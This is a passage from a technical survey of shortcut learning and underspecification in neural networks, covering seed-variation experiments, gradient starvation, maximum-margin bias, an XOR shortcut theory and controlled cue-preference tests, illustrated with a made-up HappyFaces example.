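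There are two ways to make the set of candidate rules manageable. Lee and colleagues treat two rules as the same if they give the same answers on every image in an unlabelled target set. Reading the word and counting its letters then become one rule, because no HappyFaces image contains a third word such as "GLAD". This is reasonable as long as the target images resemble those the classifier will be used on later. Daniels and colleagues instead consider only a short list of concepts that people would recognise. This removes oddities like the rule that requires both cues, but it assumes that the intended concept is on the list.

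### Why "spurious" depends on the purpose

The word on the image is a spurious cue if the developer wants to detect moods, but not if the developer wants to extract text. When the goal is to extract text, *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* counts "sad" as the wrong answer for an unsmiling face marked "HAPPY".

A mark in a real image can be a shortcut or the correct cue, depending on the task. A chest drain is a shortcut for a network that is supposed to diagnose collapsed lungs, but it was the correct cue for a network that researchers trained to find drains in the CheXpert X-rays.

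The training set does not record where the labellers looked. If they looked only at the faces in the photographs, then the expression caused the labels and the word merely accompanied them. Defining "spurious" by what caused the labels is sensible and would often give the answer the developer wants, but someone has to supply that history, just as someone has to supply the purpose. A developer can also reuse labels for a purpose the labellers never had in mind.

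### Networks that match on ordinary tests and differ elsewhere

HappyFaces has two competing rules by design. D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in networks of the kind that companies and hospitals might use, where nobody had listed the competing rules. They trained the same network several times on the same data and changed only an arbitrary detail, usually the random seed, which fixes random choices such as the starting parameters and the order of the images. They then compared the networks on ordinary held-out data and on stress tests, which use data that differ from the training data in a chosen way. If the training data and procedure determined how a network handles such data, the runs should do about equally well on the stress tests too.

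This test helps distinguish underspecification from what D'Amour and colleagues call structural failure, where the unwanted cue adds real information in the source data, so the most accurate classifier has to use it. Their example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The doctors may have known things the photograph didn't show, in which case ignoring the ink would have made the classifier less accurate on the source data. All runs should then share the defect. In an underspecified problem, a rule without the defect scores just as well, so different runs can learn different rules.

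In the largest image experiment, which used ImageNet, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 from different seeds. They also adapted 30 copies of Big Transfer (BiT), a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. The BiT copies shared their pretrained parameters but differed in the seed and in how the researchers set the starting values of the final training stage. One stress test, ImageNet-C, consists of ImageNet photographs with artificial damage such as blur. The other, ObjectNet, shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

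| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary images was also a poor predictor of its score on damaged ones, so a developer could not have found the most robust copy by choosing the one with the best ordinary score.

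These networks are not tied as exactly as the two rules in HappyFaces. The ResNet-50 copies got about a quarter of the ordinary images wrong, and two copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary images on average. On ObjectNet they disagreed on 51%, so copies with similar scores often gave different answers. The copies also differed in how well they handled damaged images, but this doesn't show that any of them used a particular shortcut.

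Researchers came closer to measuring a shortcut in an experiment with the language model BERT. They trained BERT from scratch five times and adapted each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 versions did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their scores and human ratings. For each profession, the researchers then measured how much closer a version rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". Across versions, the correlation between this gap and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Accuracy was only weakly related to this correlation, so a version did not need a strong gender stereotype to do the task well.

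The medical results are similar but come from fewer runs. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed more on pictures from a camera type absent from the training data than on the ordinary test, and this increase was statistically significant. Ten copies of a network for skin conditions varied in accuracy within some skin types, but chance could explain most of that variation.

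Fifteen networks predicted kidney injury from hospital records. When researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that weren't needed for the diagnosis, performance fell by different amounts in different networks. In a preliminary experiment, a network trained without the time of day did just as well on ordinary test data, which suggests that the time of day was an optional cue.

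### Later replications

Small differences between test scores can come from luck, since a network may do well on the particular images in a test without being better in general. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, separated luck from real differences by training 1,000 copies of a smaller network, ResNet-18, on ImageNet. If pᵢ is the share of copies that get test image i wrong, and errors on different images are independent, then luck alone produces a variance of

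(1/n²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

in the error rate on n images. Any variance beyond this reflects real differences between the copies. On the ordinary validation set, the observed standard deviation was 0.118 percentage points, but Jordan estimated the real one at only 0.034. On three sets of unfamiliar images it was between 0.179 and 0.257.

This supports the finding of D'Amour and colleagues, and the real spread on ObjectNet, 0.179, is close to theirs. But it also shows that the effect can be small. On sketches, where the copies differed most, one would need about 50 copies to expect two that differ by more than one percentage point. Copies that did well on sketches were no better on ObjectNet, so no seed gave generally better results.

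The differences can be much larger in other fields. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model six times from identical starting parameters, changing only the random seed. The error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the training collection, in which people read books aloud. On Common Voice, a more varied collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run that had done best on the book readings had the highest error rate.

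Ginjala and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. When they increased it from 100 to 460 hours of clean book readings, the gaps in error rates between groups of speakers varied more from seed to seed. Adding 500 hours of less clean recordings reduced this variation on most measures but did not eliminate it. These results roughly fit the idea that variety matters more than quantity, although the researchers could not separate the two effects statistically.

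Such differences also make it harder to compare methods. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to estimate how much more evidence medical imaging researchers need, given the variation between seeds, to claim that one model outperforms another.

Disagreement between runs is good evidence of underspecification, but agreement does little to rule it out. D'Amour and colleagues call their method conservative because changing the random seed finds only some of the rules that fit the training data. Fifty networks trained on HappyFaces could all follow the word, because gradient descent tends to find the easier of two rules that fit, even though the expression would fit the labels just as well.

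## How gradient descent settles on the easier cue

The word and the expression fit the HappyFaces labels equally well, but gradient descent systematically favors one over the other. It takes larger steps where the loss is steeper, and the loss changes more steeply with some cues than with others. A calculation with two cues shows the effect. Researchers disagree about what causes it in larger networks, and about whether a network that has learned a shortcut will later stop using it.

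### A worked example with two cues

Suppose each face comes as two numbers. The word contributes x₁, which is +3 for "HAPPY" and −3 for "SAD". The expression contributes x₂, which is +1 for a smile and −1 for no smile. The larger number represents a more prominent cue. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

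The classifier predicts "happy" when the score f(x) is positive and "sad" when it is negative. It assigns "happy" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))).

Let y be +1 for the label "happy" and −1 for "sad". The product y·f(x) is the margin, which is positive when the classifier is right and grows with its confidence. In the training data the cues always agree, so x₁ = 3y and x₂ = y, and every image has the same margin:

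m = 3w₁ + w₂

The usual loss for each image is then ln(1 + e^(−m)), and its slopes are

∂L/∂w₁ = −3q and ∂L/∂w₂ = −q, where q = 1/(1 + e^m)

Here q is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. With a step size of α, each step of gradient descent adds 3αq to the word's weight and αq to the expression's weight. If both weights start at zero, they stay in the ratio 3 to 1 throughout training, so we can write them as 3c and c.

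A smiling face marked "HAPPY" then scores 3 × 3c + 1 × c = 10c, and an unsmiling face marked with the same word scores 3 × 3c − 1 × c = 8c. The change in expression lowers the score by only a fifth, so the classifier still answers "happy".

The word's input is three times as large as the expression's, but it influences the score nine times as much. This is because an input's size counts twice, first in the slope that sets its weight and again when the classifier multiplies the input by that weight. If the two inputs were the same size, the conflict image would score exactly zero.

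Different starting weights only delay the result. A classifier that starts with a weight of 0 for the word and 1 for the expression follows the expression at first, but training still adds three times as much to the word's weight as to the expression's. Once the weights pass 0.375 for the word and 1.125 for the expression, the classifier follows the word on conflict images, even though it has classified the training images correctly throughout.

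The example assumes that the written word is a stronger input than the smile. Experiments on cue preference are needed to test whether this is true of real networks.

### Gradient starvation

The steps in this example shrink as the classifier improves, because both slopes are proportional to q. The table shows the weights and slopes at several levels of confidence, with a step size of 0.1.

| Probability given to the correct label | Word weight | Expression weight | Size of word slope | Size of expression slope | Steps so far |
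|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.3 | 0.1 | about 10 |
| 99% | 1.38 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.01 | about 100 |
| 99.9% | 2.07 | 0.69 | 0.003 | 0.001 | about 1,000 |

After 100 steps the expression's weight is 0.46 and has almost stopped growing. If the developer had trained the classifier on the same faces without the words, that weight would have reached about 2.2 in the same number of steps. The classifier already fits the labels so well using the word that little error remains for it to learn from about expressions. If someone now blanked out the word on a smiling face, the classifier would give "happy" a probability of only 61%.

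Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They analysed a small network and two cues that each identify a category with certainty, one present in every image of the category and the other in only some. They proved that if the rarer cue appears in 10% of the images, and training stops when the network is 99.99% confident about images with only the common cue, the network will be at most 72% confident about an image with only the rarer cue. This limit depends on one cue being rarer than the other, so it is not useful for HappyFaces, where every image has both a word and an expression.

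Their experiment on photographs is closer to HappyFaces. They brightened every dog picture and darkened every cat picture, so that brightness was perfectly correlated with the label, and trained a deep network on them. The network correctly classified 100% of test pictures altered in the same way, but only 43.2% of unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. It had evidently learned to use brightness. These results don't show that shrinking gradients were the reason, because they measure only final accuracy, not how the network learned each cue.

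Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave the idea a more general definition. Let s₁ be the strength of one feature in the training data, and let z₂* be the network's response to another feature at the end of training. The stronger feature starves the weaker one if

dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0

Strengthening one of two features makes the network less responsive to the other. This provably happens whenever the features differ in strength and learning one affects learning the other.

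The proof covers two labels and two slightly linked features, in a network so wide that its output is almost a linear function of its parameters. Training barely changes the internal features of such a network, whereas deep image networks learn most of theirs. A "feature" in the proof is a mathematical pattern across the training set, which may not be a cue that a person would name. In the worked example, the word and the expression always change together, so they count as one feature. The example therefore illustrates the shrinking gradient, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

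In a small experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to separate two crescents of points in a plane. It learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the crescents slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Training it longer, changing the architecture and applying several standard remedies for overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

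They also proposed a remedy called spectral decoupling, which adds a penalty for large scores to the loss. They tested it on handwritten digits, with one label for 0 to 4 and another for 5 to 9. The colour of the digit matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Accuracy on the test images was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey digits. The researchers tuned the settings of every method in this comparison on the test images, an advantage that a developer would usually lack.

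Those training sets also contained exceptions. In the worked example, which has none, the penalty would change the size of the weights but not their ratio. The same is true of any loss that depends on an image only through its score, because every slope is then a multiple of (3, 1), and weights that start at zero remain multiples of (3, 1).

### The preference for large margins

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, explain shortcut learning by the solution training reaches rather than by which cue the network learns first. They studied tasks in which the intended cue always predicts the label and the shortcut sometimes fails. A classifier could reach zero loss with the intended cue alone, and the shortcut adds no further information about the label. Yet ordinary training still produces classifiers that rely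 on the shortcut.

The explanation builds on a theorem by Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. If some set of weights classifies every training image correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss never settles on final weights, because larger ones always lower the loss further. The ratios between the weights, however, approach those of the maximum-margin solution, which is the smallest set of weights that gives every training image a margin of at least 1. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) adds that these limiting ratios depend on neither the starting weights nor the step size, as long as the steps are not too large.

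"Smallest" refers to the length of the weight vector, √(w₁² + w₂²). In the worked example, a classifier that uses only the expression needs a length of 1 to give every image a margin of 1, while one that uses only the word needs 0.333. The shortest solution has a length of 0.316, with weights of 0.3 on the word and 0.1 on the expression, again a ratio of 3 to 1. The maximum-margin solution relies heavily on a strong input because a small weight on it is enough to produce a given margin.

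The argument is harder to make when the shortcut has exceptions, because a classifier that follows the shortcut gets them wrong. Puli and colleagues simulated this case with 1,000 training examples. The intended cue was an input of ±1 that always matched the label, and the shortcut was an input of ±10 that matched it 90% of the time. Another 298 inputs were random noise. The linear classifier labeled every training example correctly. But even after 50,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

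The classifier had used the shortcut for the aligned examples and memorised the conflict examples by their noise. New examples had different noise, so accuracy was about 90% on aligned examples and about 30% on conflict ones. Memorising takes only small weights when there are few conflict examples and many noise inputs to identify them by, so using the shortcut and noise together can require smaller weights than using the intended cue.

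Puli and colleagues proved that this happens under certain conditions. Let n be the number of training examples, k the number of conflict examples, d the number of inputs and B the size of the shortcut input. If k is at least 1 but below n/10, and if

d ≥ C₁ k ln(3n) and B > C₂ √(d/k)

for certain constants C₁ and C₂, then for large n the shortcut almost certainly contributes more to the score than the intended cue does. The classifier is then no better than guessing on new conflict examples. The theorem does not cover a complete correlation, where k = 0, but nothing needs memorising in that case and the simpler calculation from the worked example applies.

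This account competes with gradient starvation. Puli and colleagues point out that spectral decoupling works on their simulated data even though the data violate an assumption of the starvation theory. They think it works because it makes the margins more equal. A classifier that relies on a shortcut has larger margins on aligned images than on conflict images, so a loss that rewards equal margins discourages the shortcut.

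They tested four such losses, including spectral decoupling, on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs in which gender is a shortcut for hair colour. Worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% with ordinary training to between 75.9% and 80.5% with the new losses on Waterbirds, and from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8% on CelebA. These are averages over only two runs, and the researchers chose the settings using validation images labelled by group. Without those group labels, the new losses still did better than ordinary training on both datasets.

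The CelebA results also depend heavily on tuning. Pezeshki and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 40.35% for ordinary training on the hair colour task, and 83.24% with spectral decoupling. Puli and colleagues found that the step size and the strength of weight decay, which keeps parameters small, could change the result of ordinary training by more than 20 points. Some of the earlier gain may therefore have come from a poorly tuned baseline.

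A loss that encourages equal margins does not help when the correlation is complete. The word alone, the expression alone and the 3-to-1 mixture can each give every training image a margin of exactly 1, so the loss does not favour any of them.

The margin theory has some support in deep networks. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on research priorities in machine learning, Lyu and Li extended the maximum-margin result to a class of deep networks and saw margins keep growing on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR. But as Pezeshki and colleagues note, these theories measure the margin in a network's internal representation, not in the image. They describe how a head combines the numbers it receives, but don't explain why a backbone would turn a word into a large number and a smile into a small one.

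### A network that has to learn a harder rule

In the worked example, both cues are single numbers, and one is larger. In images, the intended cue is often more complicated than the shortcut. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a case of this kind throughout training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual small-batch version of gradient descent.

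Each example is a list of d numbers, each either +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label on its own, so a network has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in aligned examples and the opposite of the label in conflict examples. The remaining d − 3 numbers are noise.

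| First number | Second number | Label | Third number if aligned | Third number if in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The network has two layers. Each of its p units, or neurons, computes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and multiplies the result by an output weight a. The network averages these results:

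f(x) = (1/p) Σ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x)

Both layers train together on a fresh batch of examples at each step. LaBonte and Muthukumar tracked how much of each neuron's weight went to the shortcut and how much to the XOR signal, and they divided training into three phases.

**Phase Ia** is very short. A neuron can use the shortcut only if its weight on the third number has the same sign as its output weight. About half the neurons start with the wrong sign, and by the end of this phase all have the right one.

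In **Phase Ib**, the weights grow exponentially. The two layers now reinforce each other, because a larger output weight increases the gradient for the shortcut weight and vice versa. Each step increases the shortcut weight by an amount roughly proportional to its current size. The signal weight grows by a similar percentage per step but starts the phase smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the network's prediction on a typical example is just the third number.

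**Phase II** takes up most of training, and here the shortcut begins to suppress the signal. Let γ be the network's average margin on aligned examples, r the mix rate of the training data and α the step size. The shortcut weight w then changes at each step by roughly

α w (1 − r − p(γ)), where p(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ))

The quantity p(γ) is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label of a typical aligned example. As it rises, the shortcut grows more slowly. The signal's growth also slows, by a factor of about e^(−γ), for the same reason that the expression's weight stalled in the worked example. Gradient starvation therefore also occurs here, in a network that learns its own features, without the linear approximation that Pezeshki and colleagues needed.

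The main theorem describes the result as the number of inputs d grows. For a large enough constant C, with probability at least 1 − d^(−C), the trained network satisfies

accuracy on aligned examples ≥ 1 − d^(−C)

accuracy on conflict examples ≤ d^(−C)

Accuracy thus tends to 1 on aligned examples and to 0 on conflict examples. The theorem holds for about as many examples as earlier work had shown this kind of network needs to learn XOR when there is no shortcut, so a shortage of data does not explain the failure on conflict examples.

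The theorem requires the mix rate r, the share of conflict examples, to shrink faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs d grows. Only Phase II needs this condition. The formula for the shortcut weight shows that growth stops once p(γ) reaches 1 − r. If 10% of the training examples are conflict examples, the shortcut stops growing when the network is about 90% confident on aligned ones, which is too early for the proof. With no conflict examples, the formula gives no stopping point. The theorem formally assumes a mix rate above zero, but removing the last conflict examples should only favour the shortcut.

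LaBonte and Muthukumar offer preliminary evidence that a network can learn the signal when the mix rate stays constant. In simulations with 100 inputs and 10 neurons, several neurons learned XOR, the intended rule, after about 500 steps if the mix rate was high enough. These neurons made little use of the shortcut, while others continued to rely on it. In simulations with 50 neurons and a high mix rate, the network eventually classified both kinds of example correctly.

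They also derived a formula for a single idealised neuron. Once the shortcut has stopped growing, the signal grows exponentially at a rate of

R = 2r(1 − r) ln((1 − r)/r)

This rate falls towards zero as the mix rate does. If the signal weight starts at 0.001, the formula implies the signal overtakes the shortcut after about 18 units of training time at a mix rate of 10%, 84 at 1% and 571 at 0.1%, where a unit is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The calculation ignores how the growing signal affects the margins, and there is still no proof for the whole network.

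This theory gives the most complete account here of how a network learns a shortcut, but its setting is very different from classifying photographs. The network has two layers, every input is +1 or −1, and the data contain one signal and one shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar say the results do not hold even for normally distributed inputs, and that extending them to three or more layers would be difficult.

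### Whether a network later abandons the shortcut

In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, Truong and Truong (2026) are more optimistic about long training. Their theory relies on weight decay, which shrinks every parameter by a small percentage at each step. They assume that a network can fit the labels with either a shortcut or the intended rule, that it finds the shortcut first, and that the shortcut needs larger parameters. Weight decay should then slowly push the network from the shortcut to the intended rule.

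They measure the size of the parameters by V, the sum of their squares. If α is the step size and κ the strength of weight decay, the predicted delay is proportional to

(1/(ακ)) ln(V_shortcut / V_intended)

The logarithm appears because V shrinks by a roughly constant percentage at each step. Doubling the weight decay should halve the delay. The network should keep the shortcut throughout training if weight decay is too weak, and fail to learn either rule if it is too strong.

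The assumption that the shortcut solution has larger parameters is doubtful. In the worked example, a margin of 1 requires a weight of only 0.333 on the word but a weight of 1 on the expression, so weight decay would favour the word. The analysis by Puli and colleagues also casts doubt on the assumption. Truong and Truong are themselves inconsistent, because they define the shortcut as the solution with larger parameters but say its parameters are smaller when they explain why a network finds it first.

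Another gap in their proof is that it shows only how long weight decay takes to shrink the parameters to the size the intended rule needs, not that a network with parameters of that size has learned the rule.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Truong and Truong gave each category a border colour, which was correct in 95% of the training images, and tested a six-layer network on images without borders. The theory predicts that intermediate weight decay gives the highest accuracy, but the network's accuracy was 58% to 69% with weak decay, 55% to 58% with intermediate decay and 26% to 44% with strong decay. A larger network, ResNet-18, fit the prediction, with accuracies of 73.9%, 78.1% and 74.7% in its standard form. Truong and Truong acknowledge that the predicted link between weight decay and the length of the delay did not hold on CIFAR-10.

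A drop in parameter size also didn't reliably show that a network had abandoned the shortcut. In two versions of ResNet-18 that differed only in how they rescaled their internal values, the sum of squared parameters fell by about two thirds from its peak. One version reached 78.1% accuracy on images without borders, but the other reached only 50.5%.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between about 7% and 9% at every strength of weight decay. Truong and Truong attribute this to the solutions for the bird and the background not being cleanly separated in size. That could be right, but researchers can check this condition only after training, so it does little to help a developer predict whether a network will abandon its shortcut.

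In another part of the CIFAR-10 experiment, Truong and Truong kept weight decay fixed and varied how often the border colour was correct. This part is more informative about complete correlation.

| Training images with the correct border colour | Accuracy on images without borders |
|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% |
| 80% | 74.8% |
| 95% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 10.2% |

With ten categories, 10.2% accuracy is about what guessing would give. A correlation of 95% made the network worse at recognising objects but left it well above chance, as one would expect if exceptions to the correlation led it to learn about the objects. With no exceptions, the network showed no sign of having learned to recognise the objects after 200 passes through the training images.

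## Which cues networks prefer in controlled tests

To find out whether real networks favour some cues over others, researchers train a network in the ordinary way on images made so that two or more cues predict the label equally well. They then test it on conflict images, in which the cues indicate different labels. The network "prefers" a cue if its answers match that cue on these images.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, gave the design a general form, modelled on a card-sorting test from neuroscience. Suppose that each cue has L possible values. In the training set the values always change together, so every red object might be a triangle and every blue one a square. The test set contains all combinations in equal numbers, and the researchers score the network's answers once for each cue k:

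accₖ = share of test images on which the answer matches cue k

If each cue has L possible values, a network that follows only colour scores 100% for colour and 1/L for every other cue, which is how often that cue matches the colour by chance. The score for shape would be 33.3% with three colours and three shapes, and 50% with two values per cue, as in HappyFaces.

### Digits joined to photographs

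Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made the best-known images of this kind for *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* by stacking a handwritten digit from MNIST and a small photograph from CIFAR-10 in each picture. Every picture in one category combined a zero with a car, and every picture in the other combined a one with a truck, so either half was enough to tell the categories apart. The training set had 50,000 pictures.

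To separate the cues, the researchers scrambled one half of each picture at a time, replacing it with the same half of a randomly chosen picture so that it carried no information about the label. They tested four standard networks, including ResNet-50, all of which had reached 100% accuracy on intact pictures. The results are areas under a precision-recall curve, which differs slightly from the AUC in the X-ray studies, but 0.5 again corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect separation. Every network still scored 1.00 with the photographs scrambled, but only 0.50 to 0.54 with the digits scrambled. These scores imply accuracies of roughly 100% and 50%. Two other pairings of digits and objects gave the same result.

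The networks could have learned to classify the photographs. GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy when the cars and trucks were its only cue. Because that is below 100%, the digits were also a slightly more reliable cue in practice, which might explain some of the networks' preference for them.

Shah and colleagues used artificial data, which let them define "simple" exactly. Each example was a list of numbers. A number was simple if one threshold separated the two labels, and complex if the labels alternated in five or seven bands along the number line, so that a classifier needed four or six thresholds. Networks could learn to classify perfectly from complex numbers alone, but when a single simple number was present, they used only that one, even alongside 249 complex ones.

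This is an extreme form of simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest cue that fits the labels. It persisted even when the simple cue predicted the labels less accurately than the complex ones. In one experiment, the simple number could predict at most 95% of the labels, while each of the seven-band numbers predicted all of them. The networks classified 94% to 95% of test examples correctly, and scrambling the simple number reduced their accuracy to chance. Trying 180 combinations of training settings did not help. In a similar experiment with a noisier simple cue, combining up to ten independently trained networks didn't help either, because they all made mistakes on the same examples.

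The starting parameters mattered somewhat. Shah and colleagues began training from mixtures of a random network's parameters and those of a network that already used the seven-band numbers. When the trained network made up half of the mixture or less, the final network relied on the simple number alone. Even a network that started with a complete solution based on the seven-band numbers came to use the simple number as well.

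*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) again used stacked digits and photographs and found that accuracy outside the training distribution did not rise late in training. This suggests that longer training alone will not make a network drop its shortcut. Other work has used the images to test remedies, including *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022), which extended them to ten categories.

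Stacked pictures, in which each cue has its own half of the image, are an odd test, though. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers resort to them because there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature. In ordinary photographs the cues overlap, and it is much less clear which is simpler.

### Colour, size, shape and orientation

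Scimeca and colleagues compared cues within the same object. They used DSprites, a collection of simple shapes on a black background, and added four colours. They trained three kinds of network ten times each: a plain fully connected network, the small ResNet20, and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. All three followed colour almost perfectly. The fully connected network and the transformer scored 33.3% on the other cues, the score expected if they ignored those cues. ResNet20 also made some use of size, then shape, then orientation. When the researchers left colour out of the competing cues, size became the preferred cue.

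The same test on 33,488 photographs of faces gave a weaker order of preference, with ethnicity first, then gender, then age. None of these cues fully accounted for the networks' perfect scores on aligned images, so the networks were probably also using something nobody had labelled.

The researchers looked for an explanation in the loss surface, which gives the loss at every setting of the parameters. Training moves the parameters downhill on this surface. Solutions that follow colour lay in wide, flat valleys, and those that follow orientation lay in narrow ones, which the researchers could reach only by training on conflict images labelled by orientation. To measure the size of each valley, they moved the parameters away from the solution, trained again on the ambiguous images, and found the largest distance from which the network returned to the same cue.

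They argued that the wide valleys exist because more parameter settings produce simple rules than complicated ones. If K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes a rule f, earlier theory puts the probability that randomly chosen parameters produce that rule at no more than about

p(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b are constants. Nobody can compute K(f) exactly, so the researchers estimated it by the number of parameters in the smallest ResNet20 that could learn the cue with less than 1% training error.

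| Cue | Rank by preference | Rank by valley size | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Size | 2 | 3 | 4,600 |
| Shape | 3 | 2 | 17,600 |
| Orientation | 4 | 4 | more than 273,000 |

The parameter counts rank the cues in the order that networks prefer them, while the valley sizes give the same order with size and shape swapped. Neither is strong evidence about what causes the preference. The smallest ResNet that can learn a cue measures how hard that cue is for a ResNet, so one would expect some agreement with what ResNets prefer. The inequality also describes parameters drawn at random, which is not how gradient descent finds them. The counts are still useful because a developer can obtain them for each cue separately before putting the cues in competition.

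### Cues that a network encodes but does not use

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) studied which cues a network encodes, using 100,000 images that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained a network, froze it, and then trained a linear classifier to identify each property from the network's upper layers. A property is decodable if the classifier can recover it.

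In an untrained AlexNet, an early image network, colour could be decoded perfectly from the last convolutional layer, shape less well, and texture least well. This order predicted which cue networks favoured when two cues matched the label perfectly. Networks trained on shape and colour together encoded colour almost perfectly, but shape became harder to decode from some layers than in the untrained network, even though it also predicted every label. When the two cues were shape and texture, networks favoured shape, and texture became harder to decode.

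However, the cue that the network relied on less could usually still be decoded from its backbone with above-chance accuracy. Decoding smiles from a HappyFaces classifier's backbone would therefore not show that the classifier used them.

Hermann and Lampinen also found a case in which a network favoured the easier cue even though it was less reliable. The inputs were strings of 32 zeros and ones, not images. A single linear layer could read one cue, while the other required exclusive or, the kind of rule LaBonte and Muthukumar later analysed. The harder cue matched the label 90% of the time, but the network already relied more on the easier one when it matched only 80% of the time. The training set had only 256 examples, which probably made the network less likely to use the harder cue, although it did learn that cue when the easier one was nearly useless.

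### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated two quantities that such results mix together. Predictivity is how reliably a cue indicates the label. If a cue has the value z, and its sign points to one of two labels, y = +1 or y = −1, its predictivity is

ρ = P(sign(z) = y)

Availability is how easily a network can extract a cue from the input and use it. It includes anything that makes a network more likely to use a cue than the cue's predictivity alone would justify. Availability has no single formula, unlike predictivity, so the researchers varied two things they expected to affect it: amplification, the size of the cue's contribution to the input, and nesting, the number of nonlinear steps needed to recover the cue. In the worked example with a 3 for the word and a 1 for the smile, both cues had a predictivity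 of 1, but the word had three times the amplification.

They then measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the best possible classifier would, since that classifier may also use the shortcut when both cues are imperfect. Networks favoured the shortcut when its predictivity was 0.85, compared with 0.9 for the intended cue, and its amplification was 64 times as large. The bias grew with the number of layers.

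The same bias appeared in images that each contained a circle and a square, with the colour of each shape serving as a cue. When the circle covered four times the area of the square, a ResNet-18 was biased towards the circle even if its colour predicted the label less reliably. This may help explain why classifiers so often rely on the background, which fills most of a photograph, rather than the object in front of it.

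Linear classifiers showed little of this bias, although the one in the worked example relied more on the larger input. The difference is probably due to the data. If each cue sometimes mispredicts the label, the logistic loss has one best set of weights, and enlarging an input only shrinks its weight. When the correlation is complete, many sets of weights fit the labels, so the input sizes can determine which set training finds.

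Hermann and colleagues derived a rule for which cue has more influence on a very wide network with one hidden layer and a ReLU nonlinearity. The network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product a·μ, where a is the cue's amplification and μ is its average distance from zero, which grows with its predictivity. If two cues are equally predictive, the more available one always has more influence. For predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, the values of μ are about 1.04 and 1.28, so the less predictive cue has more influence once its amplification is about 1.24 times as large as the other's. The proof relies on several approximations, and the difference between the cues first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so the result gives the direction of the preference but little information about its strength.

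The researchers could not set availability directly in photographs, but they could change it. In Waterbirds, a ResNet-18 was more sensitive to the background than the background's predictivity justified. Enlarging the bird or removing patches or colour from the background raised accuracy on conflict images. The breast scan experiments fit this pattern because field strength severely impaired the classifiers and menopausal status did much less harm, although both matched the label completely.

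*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports two difficulties in measuring availability on a real dataset. Its estimate for a shortcut rose when the shortcut's correlation with the label rose, so the estimate did not separate how easy the shortcut was to use from how well it predicted the label. The method also missed a second shortcut in Waterbirds that the network learned later than the first.

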